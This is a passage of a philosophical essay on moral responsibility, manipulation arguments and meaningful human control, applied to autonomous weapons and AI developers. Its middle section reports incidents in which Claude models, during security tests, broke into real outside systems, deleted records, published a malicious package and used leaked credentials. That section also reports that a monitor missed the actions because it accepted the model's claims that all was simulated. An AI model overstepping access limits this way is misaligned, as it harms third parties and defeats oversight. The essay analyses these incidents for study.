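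Some philosophers answer that Jones still had a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a chapter of course notes, calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some sign before he can act, and Jones could have shown a different one. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, replied that such an alternative is too slight to matter. He said it would be like alchemy if someone who isn't responsible because he has no alternatives became responsible just because he might involuntarily blush and so trigger an intervention. Fischer admitted, though, that he had no decisive argument.

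An incompatibilist's better objection is that Black never intervenes, whereas under determinism earlier causes produce everything Jones does. Frankfurt's case gives good reason to think that a lack of alternatives does not by itself excuse a person. It does not establish that a person is responsible when earlier causes produce his choice, and Fischer accepts that this is a separate question. Since Frankfurt, the dispute has been more about how Jones's act came about than about what else he could have done.

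### What guidance control requires

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses a car to distinguish two kinds of control. A driver who turns right when she could have turned left has guidance control, because she steers the car, and regulative control, because she could have steered it elsewhere. Now suppose the steering works normally when she turns right, but a fault she doesn't know about would have sent the car right however she turned the wheel. She still guides the car round the corner, but she has no regulative control over its direction. Fischer holds that responsibility for an action requires only guidance control.

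He and Ravizza therefore look at the process that produced the act, which they call the mechanism, and ask how it would have handled other reasons. With Black standing by, Jones would have performed the act however good his reasons for refraining. But the process that actually ran was Jones's own deliberation, which might have responded to those reasons. Black's intervention would have been a different process. A process can be responsive to reasons that never arise, just as a glass can be fragile even if nothing will ever strike it, so asking what the process would have done doesn't imply that Jones had the power to make things go differently.

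In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain what Fischer and Ravizza mean by "moderately reasons-responsive". The process must be regularly receptive to reasons, which means that it would lead the person to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise in a range of situations. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones. The process must also be weakly reactive, which is a much less demanding condition. It requires only one possible situation in which the same process leads the person to do otherwise for a sufficient reason.

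Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If it had cost $5 million, she would have recognised a sufficient reason not to buy it. If she would not have seen that $6 million was also too much, her receptivity would make no sense, and we should doubt that she was responsible for buying the ticket. Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

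Phobias test this last claim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobe who stays indoors even though he knows that somebody in the street needs help and that he could give it without serious risk. He recognises the reason to help but finds it extremely difficult to act on, so they count his phobia as an excuse. The philosopher Alfred Mele gave a harder example, in which an agoraphobe named Fred hasn't left his house for ten years but would leave if it were on fire. That one situation is enough for weak reactivity, so the definition makes Fred responsible for staying in on every other day, which seems harsh. Fischer was open to a stronger requirement, under which reacting only to a raging fire might not be enough.

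Todd and Tognazzini found a problem with receptivity. Suppose Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognise yours. Because he is receptive to reasons in general, the definition seems to make him responsible for slapping you, even though he could not have seen why it was wrong. One repair they consider is to require that the person be able to recognise the specific reason that counted against the act. Similarly, a machine that is right in nearly every case can still fail to detect the factor that matters most in the case at hand.

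Brainwashing is a different kind of failure. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons fluently, but somebody else has installed the process by which she does it. Guidance control therefore also requires that the process be the person's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see that her choices have effects in the world and accept that she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude, and her evidence must support both views. People usually acquire these beliefs gradually, through moral education, and nobody has to escape causation to acquire them. (Fischer has also used this condition to explain why a man whom others directly manipulate is not responsible, as *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* reports. Whether an ordinary upbringing is relevantly different is a dispute of its own.)

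The condition has the awkward consequence that a person can stop being responsible by coming to believe the argument from determinism. Mele imagines Phil, an otherwise normal, competent adult who comes under the influence of the determinist philosopher Ted Honderich, concludes that nobody is responsible, and no longer sees himself as a fair target for blame. On Fischer and Ravizza's definition, Phil is then not responsible for what he does. Fischer said he was willing to consider dropping the requirement that Phil fails to meet.

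### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory of responsibility that could tell acceptable delegation from unacceptable delegation. They did not try to prove that guidance control is the right theory. A libertarian basis threatened to rule out all delegation. Free will scepticism could not supply the distinction either, because, as they describe it, the sceptic sees no relevant difference between human actions and other natural events. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume was too permissive, since it implied that even an operator who only pushes a button when a light goes on is in control.

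Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven broaden this idea, drawing on philosophers who think a person's mind can extend into the tools she uses. If they are right, the process by which an officer acts can include a weapon, its software, its interface and the other people who operate it. The requirements of guidance control then apply to the whole process.

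Reasons-responsiveness becomes tracking, the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain what knowledge requires beyond a well-supported true belief. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You go to make coffee, and when you come back Federer is serving for the match, so you switch off, convinced that he is the champion. But rain had stopped play while you were away, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two players. Play resumes later and Federer wins. Your belief was true and you had good evidence for it, but you didn't know that he was this year's champion, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

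Nozick's remedy was a pair of conditionals. If P were false, the person would not believe P, and if P were true, she would. For a machine, write M(P) for "the machine reports that P" and □→ for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". The machine tracks P when ¬P □→ ¬M(P) and P □→ M(P). Let P be "there are children at the target". A weapon's software may correctly report that there are no children and still fail the second conditional, because it would have given the same report with a school class in view.

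Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's clearest illustration comes from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who described an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so the classifier learned to detect snow. It was right as long as new photographs followed the same pattern, but it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A good record on past cases therefore doesn't establish tracking, and a buyer who has seen only the record can't tell whether the machine responds to the animal or to the snow.

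A weapon must register the facts and also respond to them as the relevant human reasons require. If an officer's only reason for an attack is that the people at the site are carrying explosives, the weapon should not attack when they turn out to be carrying something else.

People have to decide how reliable tracking must be for each use. A robot in a hospital should respond more readily to a person's distress than a robot in a shop. Engineers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a lane without them.

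### Tracing

Ownership becomes tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to at least one human who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Philosophers already used the word for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver can't control the car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to when she was sober and chose to drink, knowing she would drive.

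With a complex machine, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the operator. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from collisions, and pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency. Van den Hoven thinks a pilot ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and then finds he can't override the system when he should, he may be responsible for the collision. If he did all he could and the designers had misunderstood their system, the responsibility may trace back to them. Designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

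At least one person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. It is not enough for one person to meet the first requirement and another to meet the second. Suppose that programmers know their weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is a responsibility gap, even though everyone acted in good faith and the programmers knew the weapon's limits.

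The words "in a position to understand" also reduce the problem that Phil raised. A general who has read Honderich and no longer believes in blame can still meet the second requirement if he is capable of seeing why others would blame him. Tracing is meant both to find a culprit after the harm and to make sure beforehand that somebody is able and motivated to prevent it.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires anyone's choices to be uncaused. Tracking concerns how a system's behaviour varies with facts and reasons, and a thermometer tracks the temperature because it works in a lawlike way. Tracing concerns what people understand, and an engineer can understand a weapon's limits because of her genes, her schooling and the test results she has read. So determinism alone doesn't show that meaningful human control is an illusion. Even if compatibilism is false, weapons will still differ in whether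 they fire when children are present.

### Claude's break-ins

Both conditions can be applied to some failures disclosed by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. In each test the model had to find a piece of secret information, the "flag", by breaking into a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which an outside firm had built, was misconfigured and allowed access to the internet.

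Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers after the test environment shut down its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also got into a third party's system after accidentally making its target unreachable. Anthropic is most concerned about the case of Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

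The testers had reason to measure how well the models could hack and, like anyone, reason not to harm outsiders. The models served the first purpose and mostly ignored the second, though it is less obvious why. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) leaned towards blaming the set-up, because it had led the models, arguably reasonably, to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. On that view, the models would have stopped if the facts had been clear to them.

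By September the company had tested that view and largely given it up. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then in effect tested Nozick's conditionals by editing the evidence at a chosen point in the record of an incident and running the model from there many times.

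| Model | What Anthropic's researchers added or changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the target was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
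| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's name | Never backed off, compared with 5.5% of reruns before the change |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the target in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in about 23% of reruns, mostly only reading data |
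| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against the target |

The husky classifier failed because it had picked up the wrong feature. Mythos 5 is more like the agoraphobe, because better evidence changed what it wrote but hardly changed what it did. Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission once somebody pointed it out, but the question of permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. Tracking requires only that the whole arrangement of people and machines respond to the right things, and this one didn't. Whether a model could itself count as reasons-responsive in Fischer and Ravizza's sense is a separate question.

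Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate. Language models did much of the grading, and a model that resumes halfway through a break-in may continue partly because the break-in is already under way. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The comparisons are also the relevant evidence for tracking, which concerns whether behaviour changes when the facts do.

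The safeguards around the models had similar faults. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the monitor also accepted the model's written claims that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The early Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to quit, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, and the model tried to quit seven more times. The researchers improved the internal research model's tracking by changing its surroundings. When they gave it a working way to quit without penalty, it abandoned the task in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

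Tracing is harder to judge. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January, but neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection until July, so nobody understood what the models could reach. Anthropic concedes that checking every internet path beforehand or watching the logs during the tests would have helped to expose the problem sooner. If being in a position to understand is enough, the break-ins trace back to people who could have checked and didn't. But if tracing requires that someone did understand, the tests were outside meaningful human control from the start.

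Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is welcome, but the company said it after the event, and tracing requires an individual who was in a position to understand both the system and her own responsibility while the tests were running. The strict reading of this condition is more demanding and gives people a reason to look, whereas the more lenient one lets a firm satisfy it merely by employing someone who might have looked.

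Determinism does not change this diagnosis. The engineers' oversight and the models' persistence both had causes, but the connection remained open because nobody had checked it, and a check would have helped to close it.

### Whose reasons should a machine track?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track a human's reasons, but they don't say which human's. A self-driving car may have to follow a legislature's traffic laws and ignore the impatience of the person in the driver's seat. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war, they think that the tracking and tracing conditions are both met and that she is plainly guilty.

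The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that this leaves the word "reason" ambiguous. A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acts, as she sees it, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose an officer orders a strike because she believes a building is an empty arms depot, when in fact families are sheltering there. A weapon that tracks her motivating reason will destroy the building, but one that tracks the normative reasons will not.

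Much of the later literature describes tracking in terms of people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theory behind tracking depends on normative reasons. A drug addict's behaviour responds very well to his craving, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug, such as the harm it does him.

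That seems right, and the Claude incidents support it. The models pursued their assigned task with great persistence, so on a narrow reading, where only the instruction counts, there was little wrong with their tracking. But they failed to respond to the harm to outsiders, which was a reason against the break-ins whether or not the prompt mentioned it.

But the correction creates a problem for supporters of the theory who use tracking to work out who is responsible, by asking whose reasons the system follows. Classical utilitarians hold that everyone has the same moral reasons, since everyone ought to promote the same total happiness. If they are right, a fact that gives the operator a reason to stop the car gives the designer one too, so tracking can't single out either of them. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible, and tracking only to decide whether the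 system responds to the right things.

His solution also handles the unlawful attack better than the original theory does. The weapon fails to track the normative reasons, because the commander had none that justified the attack. She is still responsible, because the attack traces back to her and she understood what she was doing.

### How far away can the human be?

Peter Asaro and others, who want a human decision close in time to each attack, will think that the account permits too much autonomy. It doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon, and the person who satisfies the tracing condition could be a designer who finished working on it months earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but they deny that the account permits today's weapons. In 2018, they thought that robots could not reliably tell civilians from civilians who had apparently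 taken up arms, and that a weapon that started attacks unsupervised on an unstructured battlefield would therefore fail the tracking condition.

They also doubt that military procedures alone can satisfy tracing. Before using such a weapon, a general would have to judge how it will behave in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could shut it down at once. An official rule requiring these judgments does not give her the ability to make them. People who depend heavily on computers may also come to feel less responsible for the results.

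This is a good answer to a critic who fears that the account is lax in practice, but it makes the case against autonomous weapons depend on the state of technology, because a better weapon and a better-trained general could satisfy both conditions. Anyone who agrees with the Holy See that a machine must never decide whether a person dies will want a prohibition that holds however much weapons and training improve, and an account of control and responsibility can't justify one.

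The Claude incidents give the critics of distance some support. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in bounds immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when they inserted the same reminder three turns earlier. Distance weakened the instruction even though it was clear. But Anthropic found that its newer live monitors, which are software, reliably caught this kind of behaviour and could block it, so the remedy need not be a human decision at every step.

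### Can engineers build it?

The philosophical condition "respond to the relevant moral reasons" gives a programmer little to go on. In 2021 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, proposed four properties that a design team can aim for. The team should state in advance, in moral as well as technical terms, the situations in which the system may operate. The people and the system should have adequate and compatible representations of the task and of each other. Those who carry responsibility should have the ability and authority to match it. There should also be explicit links between the system's actions and those of people who are aware of their responsibility.

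Anthropic's tests lacked the first property, because no prompt limited where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The experiment with the reminders suggests that a statement at the start of a 30-hour run might not have been enough.

In 2025, Lucas Suryana and colleagues took a more direct approach with a framework for automated cars. A supervising program compares the car's planned path with what drivers, other road users and policymakers would have reason to want, and triggers a new plan when the difference is too large. In simulations, this let a car handle everyday conflicts more flexibly, such as whether to bend a traffic rule for safety. The framework lets engineers measure one part of tracking. But somebody still has to decide how much a cyclist's safety weighs against a driver's hurry, and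 the program will apply that decision even if it is a bad one.

Training can also change how well a system tracks. In a simulated version of the hacking tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The newer models took such actions only when their reasoning described the environment as fake, which it was. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often they would take such actions against a real company.

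### Certification or command instead of control

Some writers want to replace the principle. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, prefers "meaningful human certification". People would certify that a weapon can comply with the laws of war before anyone deploys it, and nobody would have to control each attack. Kate Devitt's "meaningful human command" is modelled on the advance directives in which patients decide how doctors should treat them. A commander would deliberate beforehand and specify what an autonomous system may do in situations that move too fast for people to follow or too slowly to hold their attention.

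Both proposals differ less from meaningful human control than their names suggest. Tracking and tracing already allow people to contribute early, and a certifier or a commander could satisfy tracing. Neither proposal requires uncaused choices, so the argument from determinism is no stronger against them than against control.

Their weakness is that people must foresee what the system will meet. A certificate depends on the tests behind it, and Anthropic's testing before release had not led the company to expect misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within bounds. A directive has the same limit. The prompts in Anthropic's tests were advance instructions of a kind, and the people who wrote them didn't mention real companies because they believed the models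 could not reach any.

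## Is being shaped by genes and upbringing like being programmed by a designer?

Step 2 of the argument from determinism is that a human is programmed in the same sense as a machine. The obvious objection is that engineers wrote the computer's program, but nobody wrote the judge's. A defender can reply that this makes no difference, using what philosophers call a manipulation argument, which is the best support for step 2. If somebody had designed the judge's character so that she would pass a certain sentence, many people would hesitate to blame her for passing it. She had no more say over her genes and upbringing than she would have had over a designer's plan, so perhaps people should also hesitate to blame her when nobody designed her character.

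### Pereboom's four cases

The philosopher Derk Pereboom has defended the best-known manipulation argument since 1995. In four versions of a story, Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. In each version, earlier causes determine his decision, and he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He approves of the desire he acts on and could have resisted it. His deliberation is reasons-responsive, since it would have led him to spare White in some situations where his reasons were different. He is often selfish, but he sometimes acts on moral reasons.

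In Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would have spared her if they had left him alone.

In Case 2, the neuroscientists intervene only at the beginning of Plum's life. In Pereboom's description, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), they program him to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he will decide to kill White when these circumstances arise.

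In Case 3, Plum's family and community, rather than neuroscientists, trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist. In Case 4, he grew up like anyone else in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes gave him the same character and led him to the same decision.

Pereboom expects readers to feel that Plum is not responsible, in the sense of basic desert, in Case 1. He then challenges the compatibilist to find a relevant difference between any case and the next. If there isn't one, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else whose choices are causally determined. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in any of the cases because factors beyond his control determine what he decides.

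In an earlier version of Case 1, the neuroscientists manipulated Plum from moment to moment, and critics objected that such a Plum is more like a puppet than an agent. Pereboom now has them intervene once, by pressing a button. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he compares this intervention to everyday influences. Bad news can make people behave badly, and a foul smell can make them judge others more harshly, but nobody thinks these influences stop people from being agents.

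### A zygote made to order

Alfred Mele's version involves only one manipulated person. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature and the present state of the universe which zygote, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into someone who brings the event about. She builds that zygote atom by atom. The child, Ernie, grows up healthy and unusually self-controlled. Thirty years later, he deliberates, judges that a certain act is best, and does it, bringing about the event Diana wanted.

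The argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not responsible for the act, because of how Diana made his zygote. The second is that his zygote does not differ in any way relevant to responsibility from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe. If both are true, determinism rules out moral responsibility. Mele takes no side between compatibilism and incompatibilism.

Ernie is closer than Plum to the judge whom genes and upbringing have supposedly programmed, because nobody presses a button in Ernie's head and Diana finishes her work before he has a brain. A second boy could, by chance, grow from a zygote with exactly the same structure and live exactly the same life. If both men commit the same crime, it is hard to believe that one deserves prison and the other doesn't.

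### Accepting that Plum is responsible

Some compatibilists accept that the cases are alike and conclude that Plum can be responsible in all four. Michael McKenna defended this view in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). He takes the cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum of Case 4. He argues that someone undecided about compatibilism should treat it as an open question whether this Plum is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, the question is just as open in Case 1. Pereboom therefore can't take for granted that the Plum with the button in his brain is not responsible.

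Many people find this hard to accept, because the Plum of Case 1 seems so clearly a victim. Pereboom adds that it is unfair to give priority to intuitions about ordinary cases. Most people start out believing that wrongdoers deserve blame, and he thinks they have not faced up to what determinism implies, which the neuroscientists are meant to make vivid. He also says his argument is "not rationally coercive", and that a compatibilist who still holds Plum responsible is not being irrational.

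Mele has also questioned whether the intuition has anything to do with determinism. If the device left a tiny chance that Plum would collapse before deciding anything, his decision would no longer be determined, yet most readers would excuse him just as readily. That suggests they are reacting to the neuroscientists' interference, not to determinism. Pereboom can reply that chance wouldn't make anyone responsible either, but then the four cases alone do not establish that determinism is what excuses Plum.

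### Was the reasoning Plum's own?

Other compatibilists agree that Plum is innocent in Case 1 and look for something he lacks there that ordinary people have. McKenna called these "soft-line" replies. Fischer proposes ownership, the part of guidance control that requires the process behind an act to be the person's own. He thinks Plum doesn't own the reasoning that the button produces. But he holds that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life and he has had a lifetime to make the resulting character his own.

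Pereboom answers that if a brief outside influence destroyed ownership, nobody would be responsible for snapping at a colleague after hearing that the home team had lost. He also adds detail to show that Plum still responds to reasons. Suppose the neuroscientists induce 15 units of extra egoism, which they have calculated is just enough to make Plum kill White. If Plum had just received a larger pay rise than he expected, it would have taken 16 units, so he would not have killed White. A pay rise is a strange reason for not killing someone, so this example may show only that Plum's decision depends on his mood. But Pereboom can choose a better example, since he has already stipulated that different reasons would sometimes have changed Plum's mind.

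Eddy Nahmias suspects that readers excuse Plum because they imagine neuroscientists who would keep adjusting him until he killed White. If Plum had been kinder to begin with, he might have spared White under ordinary causes, but neuroscientists who wanted her dead would have turned up the dial on their device. Pereboom responds by limiting the device to 15 units, so that they can't compensate. He allows that some readers may waver at this point, but reminds them that the neuroscientists still calculated correctly that 15 would be enough.

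Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* goes further than Fischer, arguing that when the causes of an act run through a manipulator in this way, the act is not an exercise of Plum's agency at all. This would explain why Plum is excused in the button case, but the argument doesn't apply to Ernie, whom nobody manipulates directly.

To examine how people come by their values, Mele imagines Chuck, who has turned himself into a ruthless killer over many years, and Sally, one of the kindest people alive. Brainwashers give Sally Chuck's values overnight, and the next day she kills a man. Most people blame Chuck for his murders but excuse Sally for hers, even though she now shares his values. Mele explains that the brainwashers bypassed Sally's capacity to examine and revise her own values, and gave her new ones that she couldn't shed in time.

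His condition on a person's history is negative, because it requires only that nothing of this kind has happened to her. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees that history matters but prefers a positive condition, on which a responsible person's past must contain something that makes her responsible. Somebody who springs into existence as a fully formed adult meets the negative condition, because she has never been brainwashed, but not the positive one, because she has had no chance to take responsibility for her character.

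Both conditions excuse Sally, but neither excuses Ernie. Ernie did not yet exist when Diana assembled the zygote, so she could not have bypassed his capacities, and he has since grown up and taken responsibility in the usual way. A philosopher who bases responsibility on personal history must therefore either hold Ernie responsible or find something else in his past that excuses him.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that a person's history can't make even ordinary people morally responsible. They shape their characters through their choices, but those choices come from the characters they already had, or from luck at the time, such as a mood or a passing thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his conclusion that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". It also describes a general weakness of soft-line replies. Once a compatibilist names a condition for responsibility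 that the manipulated person doesn't meet, an opponent can rewrite the story so that the person meets it, much as Pereboom did with ownership.

### Does it matter that nature has no plan?

A manipulated person might differ from the rest of us simply because somebody made him for a purpose. Diana and the neuroscientists act on intentions, which genes don't have. Some compatibilists think this difference is enough to explain why Ernie is not responsible but a twin who came about by chance is.

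But being created for a purpose doesn't necessarily excuse a person. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the ordinary way. Even if they intend him to do something specific thirty years later, Fischer thinks their intention is completely irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. John and Mary can't guarantee the result as Diana can, but it isn't obvious why her better forecast should excuse Ernie, since his life is exactly the same from his point of view in both cases.

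Removing the designer's purpose also need not restore blame. Pereboom asks us to imagine a machine that forms by accident and affects Plum's brain just as the neuroscientists did. Anyone who excused Plum before would hardly start blaming him on learning that nobody had designed the machine.

Step 2 is fairly strong on the narrow question of basic desert. A compatibilist can treat Plum in Case 1 as an exception, but she will probably have to accept that Ernie deserves blame for his crimes even though a goddess arranged them before he was born. That is uncomfortable but not absurd, because Ernie can do everything a responsible adult can. Pereboom's conclusion is also uncomfortable, since it means nobody in a deterministic world has ever deserved blame.

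### What a designer gains

Suppose Pereboom is right that Plum deserves no blame in any of the four cases, and suppose Plum sits on a parole board. In Case 4, where he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, his decisions reflect his character, the prisoner's file and incidental influences such as hunger. In Case 1, the neuroscientists who control him through a device can decide who goes free. They could sell paroles or keep a rival in prison for years. Prisoners and the public therefore have good reason to care which Plum is on the board, whatever he deserves. If the board discovered the device, it should remove him at once, even if every member thought he was no more to blame than they were.

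Genes and physics cause Plum's decisions but don't control them in Dennett's sense because, unlike a designer, they have no goals for him and can't correct him if he releases the wrong prisoner.

AI developers are much more like the neuroscientists than genes and upbringing are. Developers have aims for a model, observe what it does, and retrain it if the results are disappointing. Nahmias expected the neuroscientists to turn up the dial if Plum proved too kind, and developers routinely do something similar. Pereboom had to stipulate a weaker device to make his neuroscientists resemble nature, but nobody has put such a limit on developers.

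A developer's influence also covers every decision the model makes. A thousand judges grow up in different families, and no one person could make all their prison sentences ten per cent longer. If a single model did the sentencing in all those courts, its developer could do this with one update, and might be able to do it secretly.

Upbringing complicates the contrast because parents, schools and armies shape people on purpose, which is why Case 3 lies between the neuroscientists and ordinary life. But parents can't rerun a childhood that turned out badly, and they have to compete with teachers, friends and books. A state that runs every school and broadcaster has more of a designer's power over its citizens, and people have long feared such states for that reason. The more one party can shape a chooser to suit itself, the riskier it is for everyone else to rely on that chooser, whichever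 theory of blame we accept.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has treated a developer's influence over its models as a threat to national security. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept this term within three days. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and the Department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

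Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out most of the reasons in a memorandum. He cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to alter the system's guardrails and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

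On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes how Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. The company has disabled some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles and values. The court noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Department considered authorised and necessary.

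Anthropic argued in its defence that it has no back door or remote kill switch. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that the company told the court it can't control how the military uses its technology. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer could escape the developer's continuing influence by never updating the model, but would then have to keep using an old one.

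The legal dispute was about what counts as manipulation. The 2018 statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad motives, so Anthropic's motives didn't affect whether it posed a risk. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that Congress meant subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her.

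The ruling does not establish that Anthropic would have disabled Claude during a war. The majority deferred to the Department on national security and wrote that it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That court found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

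The dispute is hard to reconcile with step 4, whoever wins. If nothing is lost when one determined chooser replaces another, the Department had no reason to care who trains Claude. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, objected that a vendor should not have "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's supporters may reply that refusing to help with mass surveillance is a good use of a veto. Both sides assume that it matters who shapes the machine's decisions and what they want from it.

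The armed forces make the same assumption about people. An official who vets a soldier for a security clearance asks about debts and foreign contacts, because somebody might use them to pressure her, but doesn't ask whether her character had causes. Excluding Anthropic doesn't solve the Department's problem, since any company that replaces it will also train its own models. Henderson warned that such a company would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That might give the Department more control over the developer, but it would remove a check on what the Department does with the model.

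### What evolution's products did next

People who say that evolution "programmed" us usually mean to make humans look more like machines. Taken seriously, the comparison also implies that evolution delegated to us, and it doesn't suggest that delegating is safe.

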